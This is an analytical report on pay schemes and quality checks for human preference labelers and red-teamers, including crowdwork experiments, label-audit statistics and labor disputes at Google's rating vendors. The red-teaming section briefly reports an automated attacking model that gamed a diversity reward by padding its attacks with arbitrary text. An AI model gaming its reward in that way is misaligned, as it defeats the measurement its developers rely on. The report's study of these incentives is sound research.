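*When Does More Money Work?* (Ye, You and Robert, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from 152 workers. The researchers offered $0.40 or $1.00, also one offer at a time, for two short tasks: clicking on a moving button for two minutes, and reading instructions that contained a hidden request to ignore the question below. The higher payment didn't improve performance on either task. But workers who were paid $1.00 rated their pay about 0.75 points fairer on a five-point scale, and each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 5.6 more clicks, compared with an average of 147. The researchers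 conclude that pay improves effort through perceived fairness.

The evidence for this is weak. Ye and colleagues measured perceived fairness after the tasks, so people who had done well may have felt better about the pay. Higher pay didn't increase clicks overall either, so if perceived fairness increased them, something else must have offset the increase. The reading result is also compatible with Robertson and Yoon's. With about 75 people in each group and a pass rate of 82 percent, Ye and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points, roughly what Robertson and Yoon found for each reading question.

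### Raises and cuts

Yin and colleagues gave workers two similar tasks in a row. About 1,200 workers clicked on alternating buttons, and about 1,300 looked for five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on the quality of the work or the time workers spent on it.

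Changing the bonus between tasks affected performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 0.30 more differences than workers who stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents did worse by 0.62 differences than those who had 4 cents throughout, although both groups were now offered the same bonus. This fits Mason and Watts's finding that people judge pay against the rate they have seen.

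The result matters for feedback workers because Mercor and Outlier have reportedly cut pay for people already at work, but it probably overstates the effect of a typical cut. Reducing the bonus from 8 to 4 cents had no detectable effect. The smallest cut that did have one, from 16 to 4 cents, was 75 percent, while Mercor's cut from $21 to $16 an hour was 24 percent. Yin and colleagues also excluded workers who could not say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, and these were probably the least attentive. On the other hand, a worker who has lived on $21 an hour for months has more reason to mind a cut than someone who saw a 32-cent offer five minutes ago.

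### Bonuses for quality

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explained much of the disagreement by varying the task. They first asked 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors. Everyone received 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding 75 percent of the errors that other workers found, while others received the extra dollar regardless of performance. Both groups found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who got only the 50 cents. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

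The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus had no effect, while workers found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar. Targets of 25 and 75 percent had similar effects, although the evidence for the 25 percent target was weaker. A target of 100 percent did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up. The earlier failures look less surprising because Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, and even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay.

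*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, tested 14 incentive schemes, with bonuses of only 3 cents on a 30-cent task. Most schemes had little effect. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), two of them each added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. One penalized workers who disagreed with others, and the other rewarded workers who predicted others' answers. Both are risky for preference labels, because a worker who honestly holds a minority view earns more by hiding it. The developer would then collect guesses about the majority's taste, and the errors would lean toward the majority view.

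Ho and colleagues next tried three other tasks. Bonuses helped when workers had to spot differences between pictures, but had no clear effect when 220 workers transcribed handwriting or when 400 transcribed short recordings of accented speech. In the handwriting task, workers already got 95 percent of the words right. In the speech task they got only 75 percent, which left plenty of room to improve, but extra pay doesn't help people hear words they can't make out.

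The researchers suggest that buyers run a small pilot at fixed pay and plot the time each worker took against the quality of their work. If quality does not rise with time, a bonus will probably not help. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with finding 0.42 more errors, but in both kinds of transcription, time and quality were unrelated. The test can mislead because slow workers may be distracted rather than diligent. In Robertson and Yoon's experiment, three of the four groups spent the same average time but scored quite differently.

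Why did the unconditional dollar work? Ho and colleagues propose that workers always fear rejection, so that even flat pay depends on quality in their minds. In their model a worker chooses the quality that maximizes

base pay × chance of receiving it + bonus × chance of receiving it − cost of the effort,

where both chances are the worker's own guesses and rise with quality. Higher pay raises the stakes and so buys care. In support, they told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee payment. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers with no guarantee.

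Fear of rejection does not fully explain the figures from Ho and colleagues. If it did, extra pay should have stopped improving work once payment was guaranteed, but the reported differences imply that workers with the guarantee still found about 1.5 more errors when they received the unconditional dollar. Gratitude or a sense of fairness may account for some of this. An experiment on the freelance site oDesk, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a surprise raise from $3 to $4 an hour improved work more than offering $4 from the start. When they tested for this effect with the picture task, surprise made no difference.

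### Whether piece rates worsen the work

*Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* (Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the Holmström-Milgrom prediction. About 2,700 workers on Mechanical Turk spent ten minutes typing fragments of a Latin text from images. All received $2, and some received an extra 1 or 5 cents for each fragment, right or wrong. Workers without a piece rate submitted an average of 22.2 fragments. Both piece rates raised this by about 1.4 fragments, or 6 percent, so workers did no more at 5 cents than at 1 cent.

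The piece rate did not affect accuracy. On average, the typed fragments differed from the originals by 1.8 percent. Fest and colleagues suspected that workers were being careful to protect their pay and approval ratings, so they told another 400 workers that nobody would check for errors and that approval was automatic. Those workers were just as accurate, and the researchers conclude that online workers take some pride in doing a decent job.

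This is the best evidence against the fear that piece rates ruin data, but it doesn't carry over easily to the 50-cent preference label. Someone typing a Latin fragment has to press about fifty keys, so being careless saves little time unless they enter nonsense. A rater who clicks on one of two long answers without reading them saves three quarters of the time, and the click looks the same as a considered one. Fest and colleagues also admitted only workers with at least 500 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98 percent. They cite a field study of Chinese factory workers that strongly supported the prediction. That study argues that its setting differed from others because the employer truly could not observe quality.

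### Clear rules against a bonus

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared the effects of money and better instructions. They recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific, a quarter of whom had labeled data before. Each participant labeled the same 100 photographs of building entrances, marking whether each entrance was barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

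The researchers assigned the workers at random to one of three sets of instructions. The "standards" group read only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. The "rules" group read that an entrance must have no steps, that a doorstep of up to 2 centimeters is acceptable and that a ramp must have a handrail. A third group received incomplete rules, without the height limit or the handrail. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

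| | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus, all instructions | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus, all instructions | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

Rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over standards, or 14 percent. The bonus added 1.9 points. Laux and colleagues call this 3 percent in their introduction, though the figures in the table work out at 2.4. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among workers with full rules. The group with both did best, at 86.7 percent according to the results section. (The abstract has 87.5.)

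Rules also changed the direction of the errors. Workers given standards recognized most accessible entrances but only 60 percent of inaccessible ones, so their mistakes leaned toward calling a building accessible. With rules, workers recognized 76 percent of the inaccessible entrances. Higher pay would not have fixed these systematic errors, because the workers would still not have known about the handrail.

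The comparison favors rules because the researchers labeled the photographs by the same rules they gave the rules group, so those workers knew some of the criteria for a correct answer. Someone in the standards group who accepted a ramp without a handrail may have been right under their own instructions. Laux and colleagues reply that workers with the rules still made errors, that differing interpretations are undesirable for accessibility, and that the rules come from German building codes. These are fair points about entrances, but the 14 percent measures agreement with the buyer's definition, which the buyer must have before it can write rules.

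The bonus was also a weak test of whether money improves accuracy. If the two halves of the rules group were equal in size, those without a bonus scored 84.5 percent. At that accuracy, a worker has about an 81 percent chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right, compared with about 86 percent at an accuracy of 86.7 percent. Working harder raised a typical worker's expected bonus by only about 17 pence. The researchers paid roughly £2.60 per person, mostly for accuracy the workers would have reached anyway, or more than £1 for each additional correct label. A stricter target, or a few pence for each correct answer, might have achieved more for the same money.

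It isn't clear how large the bonus was relative to the base pay. The instructions for the bonus groups described £4.50 as an hourly rate, but elsewhere Laux and colleagues say they paid £4.50 for the whole study, which took less than five minutes on average. If £4.50 was the hourly rate, the base pay came to about 35 pence and the bonus was more than eight times as large. If it was the payment for the whole study, everybody earned the equivalent of more than £50 an hour, and the bonus added two thirds to very generous pay. The experiment gives good grounds for writing clear rules before raising pay, but little evidence about what happens when pay is low.

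### From doorways to chatbot answers

These experiments apply to some kinds of preference label more than others. Proofreading is a fair model for checking a chatbot's answer for false statements or broken code, since a rater who looks longer will find more errors. Robertson and Yoon's reading questions resemble comparing two long answers, so the effect of base pay on them is the most worrying result for a buyer that pays little. Judging which of two poems is better is closer to the task with speech recordings, where extra effort may not help.

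A bonus for accuracy also requires a correct answer to check against. Whether an entrance has a step is a matter of fact, but two careful people can disagree about which reply is more helpful. *How Humans Help LLMs* models bonus contracts that depend on monitored label quality, so the bonuses work only as well as the monitoring. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a trial in which 90 Prolific workers gave preference labels for answers from a safety dataset and could earn 50% more if they got the gold questions right. Since all of them were offered the bonus, the trial does not show how they would have worked without it.

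The experiments also lasted only minutes, so they could not test whether workers take more care on a project worth keeping for six months. They paid cents or a few dollars, often to people looking for extra income. Low pay over a year may tire people, force them to work longer hours or make them take on several projects at once, and a ten-minute task would not show these effects. The evidence that the level of pay hardly matters is therefore weakest for full-time feedback workers, whose livelihood depends on that pay.

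### Paying for successful attacks

Red-teaming makes the problem of counting worse, because the buyer wants faults it doesn't yet know about. Suppose it pays $20 for each successful attack. A worker who has found one can reword it in five minutes and earn $240 an hour. Finding a new kind of fault takes four hours on average and earns $5 an hour. To make searching as attractive as rewording, the buyer would have to pay 48 times as much for a new fault as for a repeat, or pay nothing for repeats. Workers who are paid only for success, as some at Outlier were, will also sensibly avoid the hardest targets.

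If buyers refuse to pay for repeats, someone has to decide what counts as a repeat. Researchers have had the same problem when training models to attack other models. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) multiplied a reward for success by a reward for variety, then had to penalize length because the attacking model could make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

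There is little direct evidence about people. In the early exercise described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 307 Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations and another 17 people from Upwork $20 an hour, whether or not their attacks succeeded. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and some people were much better at it than others. Paying per conversation lets the quickest workers dominate the data even if they are not the most inventive, although a few enthusiasts might have done so under any scheme.

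Hourly pay, too, has a weakness, because it may leave workers with little motivation to keep searching for faults. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, warns that red-teamers may lack motivation, or grow bored and stop looking for new attacks. The developer could then think its safeguards are stronger than they are. The hypothetical developer in the paper uses both contractors and a public competition with prizes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies past exercises by features that include whether they offered money, but this does not show which incentive uncovers more faults. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns human red-teamers to hourly pay or pay per success and then counts the distinct faults they find. Such an experiment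 would be cheap to run with a few dozen workers in each group.

### Matching the scheme to the task

The choice depends mainly on how much time carelessness saves, whether effort improves the result and whether the buyer can recognize good work afterwards.

| Task | Scheme | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting short items by definite rules | Piece rate based on careful speed, with audits | Vague rules that no rate can correct |
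| Finding false claims or faulty code | Hourly pay plus a substantial bonus for verified finds | A target so easy or so hard that it changes nothing |
| Comparing long answers | Hourly pay without tight time limits, and steady work for careful raters | Dawdling, or projects too short to be worth keeping |
| Judging taste or values | Hourly pay with no bonus for agreeing with others | Workers who still guess what the buyer wants |
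| Transcribing or translating difficult material | Skill tests, then a rate that keeps able people | Money spent on effort when the limit is ability |
| Red-teaming | Hourly pay plus prizes for new kinds of fault | Superficial variations that pass as new |

A buyer that insists on a piece rate should base it on how long careful work takes. If a comparison takes four minutes and the buyer wants raters to earn $20 an hour, the rate is $1.33. At the audit rate in the example above, each careless label caught must then cost the worker $20. Few vendors could collect that much, which is a good reason to pay for long comparisons by the hour.

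How the developer pays the vendor matters as much as how the vendor pays raters. If the developer pays a fixed price per label, the vendor is on a piece rate and gains from speed just as a worker would. Even if the vendor pays raters by the hour, it has reason to set tight time limits and little reason to pay for care that the developer will not notice.

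## How to measure the quality of preference labels

Developers can reward careful labeling only if they can recognize it. This is hard with preference labels because careful workers can choose differently, so the usual test of quality, whether workers agree, can mark careful work as poor.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality for *Data Annotation as Measurement* and interviewed ten researchers who had labeled data themselves, nearly all of whom had also managed labeling projects. Most of the researchers tried to reach high agreement among labelers. They acknowledged that agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt that outsiders would not accept the data without it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* treats labeling as a form of measurement, in which reliability (whether a result repeats) differs from validity (whether it measures what was intended).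 For example, if workers all misread an instruction in the same way, their labels will agree but won't measure what was intended.

### Why workers disagree

A careless worker hasn't read the answers properly. A careful worker may lack the knowledge to see that one answer gives a dangerous drug dose. Two careful and knowledgeable workers may want different things from a chatbot. More effort helps in the first case, and perhaps in the second if the worker can look up the facts.

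The task itself can also produce poor labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one worker, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Some workers may have no preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. A worker who has to choose between two equally good greetings may also answer at random.

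| Cause of disagreement | Same worker, asked again | Easy gold questions | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes the answer | Misses some | Better incentives or a different worker |
| Lack of knowledge | May repeat the mistake | Passes | Training, or someone who knows the subject |
| Honest difference | Repeats the answer | Passes | Recording both views |
| Unclear criterion | Repeats the answer | Passes | Clearer instructions |
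| No real preference | Often changes the answer | Passes | An option to call it a tie |

Both checks give the same results whether workers honestly disagree or the criterion is unclear. To tell these apart, a buyer has to ask workers how they understood the instructions.

### The attentive share

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang, Ma and Li reduce a worker's care to one number, the attentive share *a*. The worker judges a comparison with care with probability *a*, and otherwise flips a coin. If a share *p* of careful people would prefer answer A, the chance that this worker records A is

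*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*)/2.

With *a* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.9, that is 82 percent. A careful worker can still record B, because careful people differ.

The model assumes that *a* is the same for every comparison, although a tired worker may skip the long ones. It also assumes that careless workers choose at random, but many probably follow a habit, such as picking the longer answer, which biases their errors in the same direction.

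To estimate *a*, a buyer compares a worker's labels with some reference, such as an expert's labels, and counts how often they match. Under the model,

match rate = (1 + *c* × *a*)/2.

*c* measures how informative the reference is. It is 1 if a fully careful worker would always match the reference, and 0 if that worker would match it half the time. For an expert check, *c* is the average of 4 × (*p* − ½) × (*q* − ½), where *q* is the chance that the expert prefers A. If both chances are 0.9, *c* is 0.64 and a careful worker matches the expert 82 percent of the time. If both are 0.7, *c* is 0.16 and the match rate falls to 58 percent.

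### How many labels each check needs

Suppose a buyer wants to tell a worker who is always careful from one who is careful 80 percent of the time, with at most about a 5 percent risk of mistaking either for the other. A comparison is "clear" if 90 percent of careful people prefer the same answer and "close" if 70 percent do. The formula gives the following numbers.

| Reference | Match rate if always careful | Match rate if careful 80% of the time | Labels needed per worker |
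|---|---|---|---|
| Another worker, careful 80% of the time (clear) | 75.6% | 70.5% | about 810 |
| An expert (clear) | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| An expert (close) | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,300 |
| Gold questions | 100% | 90% | about 30 |
| The same worker again, if careful workers contradict themselves 1% of the time | 99% | 89.2% | about 60 |

#### Agreement between workers

Comparing workers with one another costs little, but each worker's score also depends on the other worker's mistakes. Agreement across a whole dataset is even less informative about individual workers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split people's preferences into random halves and compared the results. The halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97, which is good evidence that the overall preference is stable. But random answers average out in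 both halves, and a bias that all the workers share appears in both, so reliability could be just as high with many careless workers.

#### Comparison with experts

*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates the minimum number of labels that any test would need to inspect, even one that used the true share of people who prefer each answer. On three public datasets, reducing the risk of error to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 labels per worker. A fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner. The researchers estimated some of these preference shares with reward models, so the numbers are rough.

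In the paper's example, a worker produces 1,000 labels a week. To assess this worker weekly, an expert would have to examine a few hundred of those labels. At two minutes each, 300 labels would take ten hours. A buyer that could afford this for every worker could have the experts do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts' labels.

#### Gold questions

Gold questions need far fewer labels because a careful worker should get nearly all of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a 2025 study, requires that gold questions have certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. The researchers scored the available comparisons with a reward model and picked those where the two responses' scores differed most. They suggest that human experts then screen the selection. Among the tenth of comparisons with the largest score gaps, the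 model's choice matched the recorded one more than 90 percent of the time on most of six datasets. The study recommends using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, which fits the estimate of 30 above if careful workers occasionally make mistakes.

In the study's trial, 90 workers each answered nine questions, two of which were gold. For half the workers, the gold questions looked like the others. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

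| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good workers from weaker ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructed ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 45 workers in each half it could easily be due to chance. Two questions are also far too few to judge a worker. Someone guessing at random would pass both a quarter of the time, and the workers who failed still got four fifths of the other answers right.

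The two requirements also conflict. In a dataset of mostly close comparisons, a question with an obvious answer stands out, and a worker who notices this can read only the obvious questions and guess on the rest. Gold questions therefore measure care on easy comparisons, even though the developer may have bought the labels for the hard ones.

#### Asking the same worker again

A buyer can also give a worker some comparisons twice and check whether the answers match. This requires neither an expert nor a correct answer, and it doesn't penalize workers for unusual tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that this method usually works better than expert checks, and that its advantage is largest when most comparisons are close.

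Some careless workers also pass the consistency check. A worker who always picks the first answer will be perfectly consistent unless the buyer reverses the order the second time, and one who always picks the longer answer will be consistent even then. The formula also assumes that a worker who was careful the first time is careful the second time. If lapses are independent and preferences are perfectly stable, a match rate of 90 percent means an attentive share of about 0.89, rather than the 0.80 given by the formula.

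### When careful people change their minds

The low number of repeats in the table depends on careful annotators rarely contradicting themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes they do so 1 percent of the time in its main simulations and also tests rates of up to 10 percent.

Evidence from October 2026 suggests a much higher rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

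If all ten people were fully careful both times, a careful worker's match rate is 68 percent rather than 99. The buyer in the table would need about 1,900 repeats per worker, almost two weeks' output for the worker who produces 1,000 labels a week. If careful people do match themselves 99 percent of the time, the same result means these ten people were careful only 37 percent of the time. The match rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

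The sample is tiny, and tastes in personalized answers may be less stable than judgments about code. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. Still, the result counts against the simple version of the check. Acting on it also meant discarding most of the data, because the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, 291 of 821 judgments.

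The waiting time also matters, because a worker may remember the first answer after ten minutes, and the worker's taste may have changed after a month. Harvey and her coauthors found no agreed interval, and few teams use the check. They cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, reported it.

A sensible buyer would use gold questions to check for carelessness and repeated questions to find comparisons on which people have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an unstable answer can still carry information. Someone who chooses A in three quarters of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can justify training on it. They would exclude answers that reflect no preference, or give them less weight.

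### Paying for measured quality

A buyer that can estimate how carefully a worker labels can tie pay to that care. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares two simple contracts with an ideal one, in which the buyer observes the worker's care directly. Under linear pay, the worker's earnings rise steadily with the share of checked labels that pass. Under a pass-or-fail contract, the worker gets a single bonus for reaching a set share. Each contract's shortfall is how much worse off it leaves the buyer than the ideal contract would.

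With *n* checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under linear pay and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the single bonus. No contract shrinks it faster than 1/*n*. To cut the shortfall by 90%, a buyer that checks 100 labels per worker would need to check 1,000 under linear pay and about 5,400 under the single bonus.

Workers who dislike risk want higher average pay if chance affects what they earn. Suppose a worker is careful 84 percent of the time and so gets 92 percent of gold questions right. With 50 gold questions a week at $1 per correct answer, the worker earns about $46 on average, and within $4 of that in most weeks. A $58 bonus for getting at least 45 right costs the buyer the same on average, but the worker gets nothing in about one week in five.

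Under the single bonus, more checks reduce this risk only slowly because the worker responds to them. When a hundred checks make the outcome more predictable, a worker who was comfortably above the mark can take a little less care and still expect to pass. This brings the worker closer to the mark, where bad luck can still make them miss it. Linear pay has no such mark, so luck averages out as the number of checks grows.

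For a buyer, this favors many small payments for checked labels over one large prize. But the rates describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks, not its size, so a single bonus might do as well when the buyer checks few labels. If workers don't mind risk, linear pay can match the ideal contract no matter how few labels the buyer checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* adds that linear pay gives the buyer less control over how much care workers choose to take, whereas workers can see from a pass mark what the buyer expects.

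The quality of the check matters more than the choice between the two contracts. Under linear pay, halving *c* more than quadruples the number of checks needed for the same shortfall. Basing pay on a weak check also encourages workers to game it. If pay depends on repeating earlier choices, workers can earn the full amount without reading the answers by always picking the longer one.

### When strain affects many workers at once

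All these checks look for individual workers who fall short. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a problem that could affect a whole workforce. People who label distressing material for long shifts may gradually change what they prefer. The paper proposes that strained workers would favor answers that comfort the user immediately and are slow to suggest practical help. A vendor's workers often share schedules, rules and material, so the preferences of many workers could shift in the same direction.

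Suppose workers make a fifth of the labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The share of all labels that favor that answer then rises by 3 percentage points (0.2 × 15). Collecting twice as many labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. Measuring agreement between workers won't reveal it either, because workers whose choices shift in the same direction still agree with each other.

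Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If workers come in groups of *m* and the correlation between their answers within a group is *r*, the effective number of independent workers is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 workers who give one label each count as about 48 independent workers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation among feedback workers.

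The audit they propose would look for several traces in the labels:

- a worker's choices drift during a session, or over weeks on the same project;
- the drift is larger for prompts about abuse, self-harm or loss, and grows when a worker has recently seen many of them;
- many workers' choices shift together when a vendor changes its policies or sends out more disturbing material.

The first and third traces are hard to establish without worker identifiers, which public datasets often lack. Timestamps may still show sudden changes across the whole dataset. Each trace can also have an innocent cause, because workers learn, developers rewrite the guidelines, and new models produce different answers to compare. The audit would have to control for the topic, the model version and the guidelines. If the labels are stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis loses support.

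Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that this has happened to the people who supply preference labels or has affected any model. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Workers may move between that work and preference ranking, but public sources don't show how often. The idea is plausible enough to justify an audit, and vendors already hold the session records it would need.

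### The harm that checks can do

A check that compares workers with the majority can remove the wrong people. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, found that some Mechanical Turk workers were labeling posts without reading them. The researchers compared each worker with the majority of the seven others who had labeled the same post. They classed workers who matched the majority less than 25 percent of the time as malicious and replaced their labels. They put workers who matched it at least half the time on an approved list. This was a reasonable response, but most of the posts took neither side, so a worker who chose "neither" every time without reading would also have been on the list.

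The same rule would be worse for preference labels. Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer short answers and 30 percent prefer detailed ones, and each comparison offers one of each. A careful worker who prefers detail would never match the majority, while someone flipping a coin would match it half the time, so the rule would keep the coin-flipper and dismiss the careful worker. The remaining workers would learn to pick the answer they expect most people to choose. Bonuses for predicting other workers' answers are risky because they create the same incentive.

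Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as a sign that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction and so doesn't average out. But a large change doesn't prove that the filtered labels are better. Some of the removed raters may have been torn between two reasonable views, and removing raters at random would also flip some close votes.

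Checks cost workers money too. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reviewed every submission to a Mechanical Turk task by hand and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 (49.2 percent) because they ignored the instructions or were obviously not done honestly. The paper's average times imply that the rejected submissions took about 32 hours in total. If rejected work went unpaid, as Mechanical Turk allows, any honest workers among those rejected lost both the time and the money.

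Harvey and her coauthors describe managers who respond to low agreement by rejecting large amounts of work and refusing to pay for it. If the instructions were unclear, this punishes workers for the manager's mistake, and the next group of workers will disagree just as much. Harvey and her coauthors recommend finding the cause first, for instance by letting workers mark a comparison as impossible to judge.

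At two minutes a label, even a fair check that repeats 60 comparisons adds two hours to a worker's week. If the vendor pays only for new labels, those two hours are unpaid, and a worker who earns $15 an hour for a 30-hour week averages about $14.06 an hour instead.

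## How to recognise rushed, fake and machine-written feedback

Gold questions and repeated comparisons test the labels themselves. Vendors also hold records of how workers produced the labels, such as how long each task took, what the worker typed and where they logged in. These records can expose work that was rushed, invented or done by someone other than the registered worker, though every warning sign also has innocent explanations. Several such failures have become public since 2023, and low pay explains only some of them.

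### Google's raters and the three-minute deadline

In 2023, as Google tried to catch up with ChatGPT, it relied on thousands of raters from outside companies such as Appen and Accenture. Six of them told Bloomberg that their work had grown in volume and complexity. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that raters could earn as little as $14 an hour and had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. One example in their instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes to audit an answer.

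At 240 words a minute, a rater needs two and a half minutes to read 600 words, which leaves 30 seconds to check them. But for ratings of helpfulness, the instructions told workers to rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search and said a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. One sample answer misdated a Michael Jackson film by five years, which the guidelines called a minor error. A rater who let a false claim through may therefore have been following instructions.

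Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, warned Congress that the pace could make Google's chatbot "dangerous", and said an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed his account of the flagging. It said that some workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and that its suppliers determined working conditions. Appen dismissed six raters that June, citing business conditions, and reinstated them within weeks after they complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize.

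Allen (2024), a Google Search rater in Oklahoma and an officer of the Alphabet Workers Union, wrote in *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* that Google itself sets raters' time limits and decides which ratings count as correct. Allen had earned $14 an hour for almost two years and said newer raters were starting at $12 or even $10. In April 2024 Google dropped a requirement, announced in 2019, that its vendors pay at least $15. It said the change clarified that it did not employ these workers.

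Whoever sets the time limit also helps to set the cost of a rating. At $14 an hour, a three-minute rating costs 70 cents, and cutting the limit to two minutes saves a third of that without changing the hourly wage.

Nobody has published the timing records that would show how much raters rushed. If a time limit is too short, many tasks should end just before the deadline, and raters should spend little more time on long answers than on short ones. A short time on one task is much weaker evidence of rushing, because some answers are easy to judge. In 2023, raters saw an answer that was a list of 43 words, 42 of them "woke", which a careful person could reject in seconds.

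### Growth, time limits and dismissals at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic began supplying Google with better-educated "super raters" in May 2023. By that summer it was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it then used staffing agencies to find more, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Workers told The Christian Science Monitor they felt misled by the agencies' recruiters. One source said the recruiters were desperate for labor because the work burned people out so quickly.

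In December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic's raters to stop skipping prompts that required specialist knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says raters were told to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work. That defense is reasonable if the notes stay attached to the ratings, because Google can then ignore a novice's view of a drug dose and keep the same person's view of the layout. If the notes get lost, uninformed ratings will look like any others in the dataset. A sudden drop in skipped tasks would reveal the policy change, but it would not mean that workers had become careless.

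Workers on Google projects also faced strict time limits, a common complaint in the union's survey. One contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five minutes for each fact-checking task and that the company monitored this closely. Another recalled the man in charge of Google rating projects telling workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. This is only one worker's recollection, but it is the most direct evidence in these cases that competition for a large buyer's contract led to hurried work.

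Pay varied widely among people doing similar work. In the raters' own survey, reported in Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalists averaged $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85, though some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32. About 70 percent of promoted workers received no raise, and some people declined jobs as reviewers for that reason. Underpaying reviewers may damage the data more than underpaying raters, since reviewers catch other people's mistakes. However, the letter is a demand for higher pay and includes no error rates.

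GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. It also fired Ricardo Levario, a super rater who had helped circulate a union survey on pay and conditions in January. Eidelson (2025) describes in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* how the company restricted the use of its internal social channels two weeks after the survey, and how a manager told staff that pay was not an appropriate subject for them. The union filed a complaint with the labor board. Google answered that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent, employed the raters and was responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic later fired two more workers in disputes over organizing. The company declined to comment for that article.

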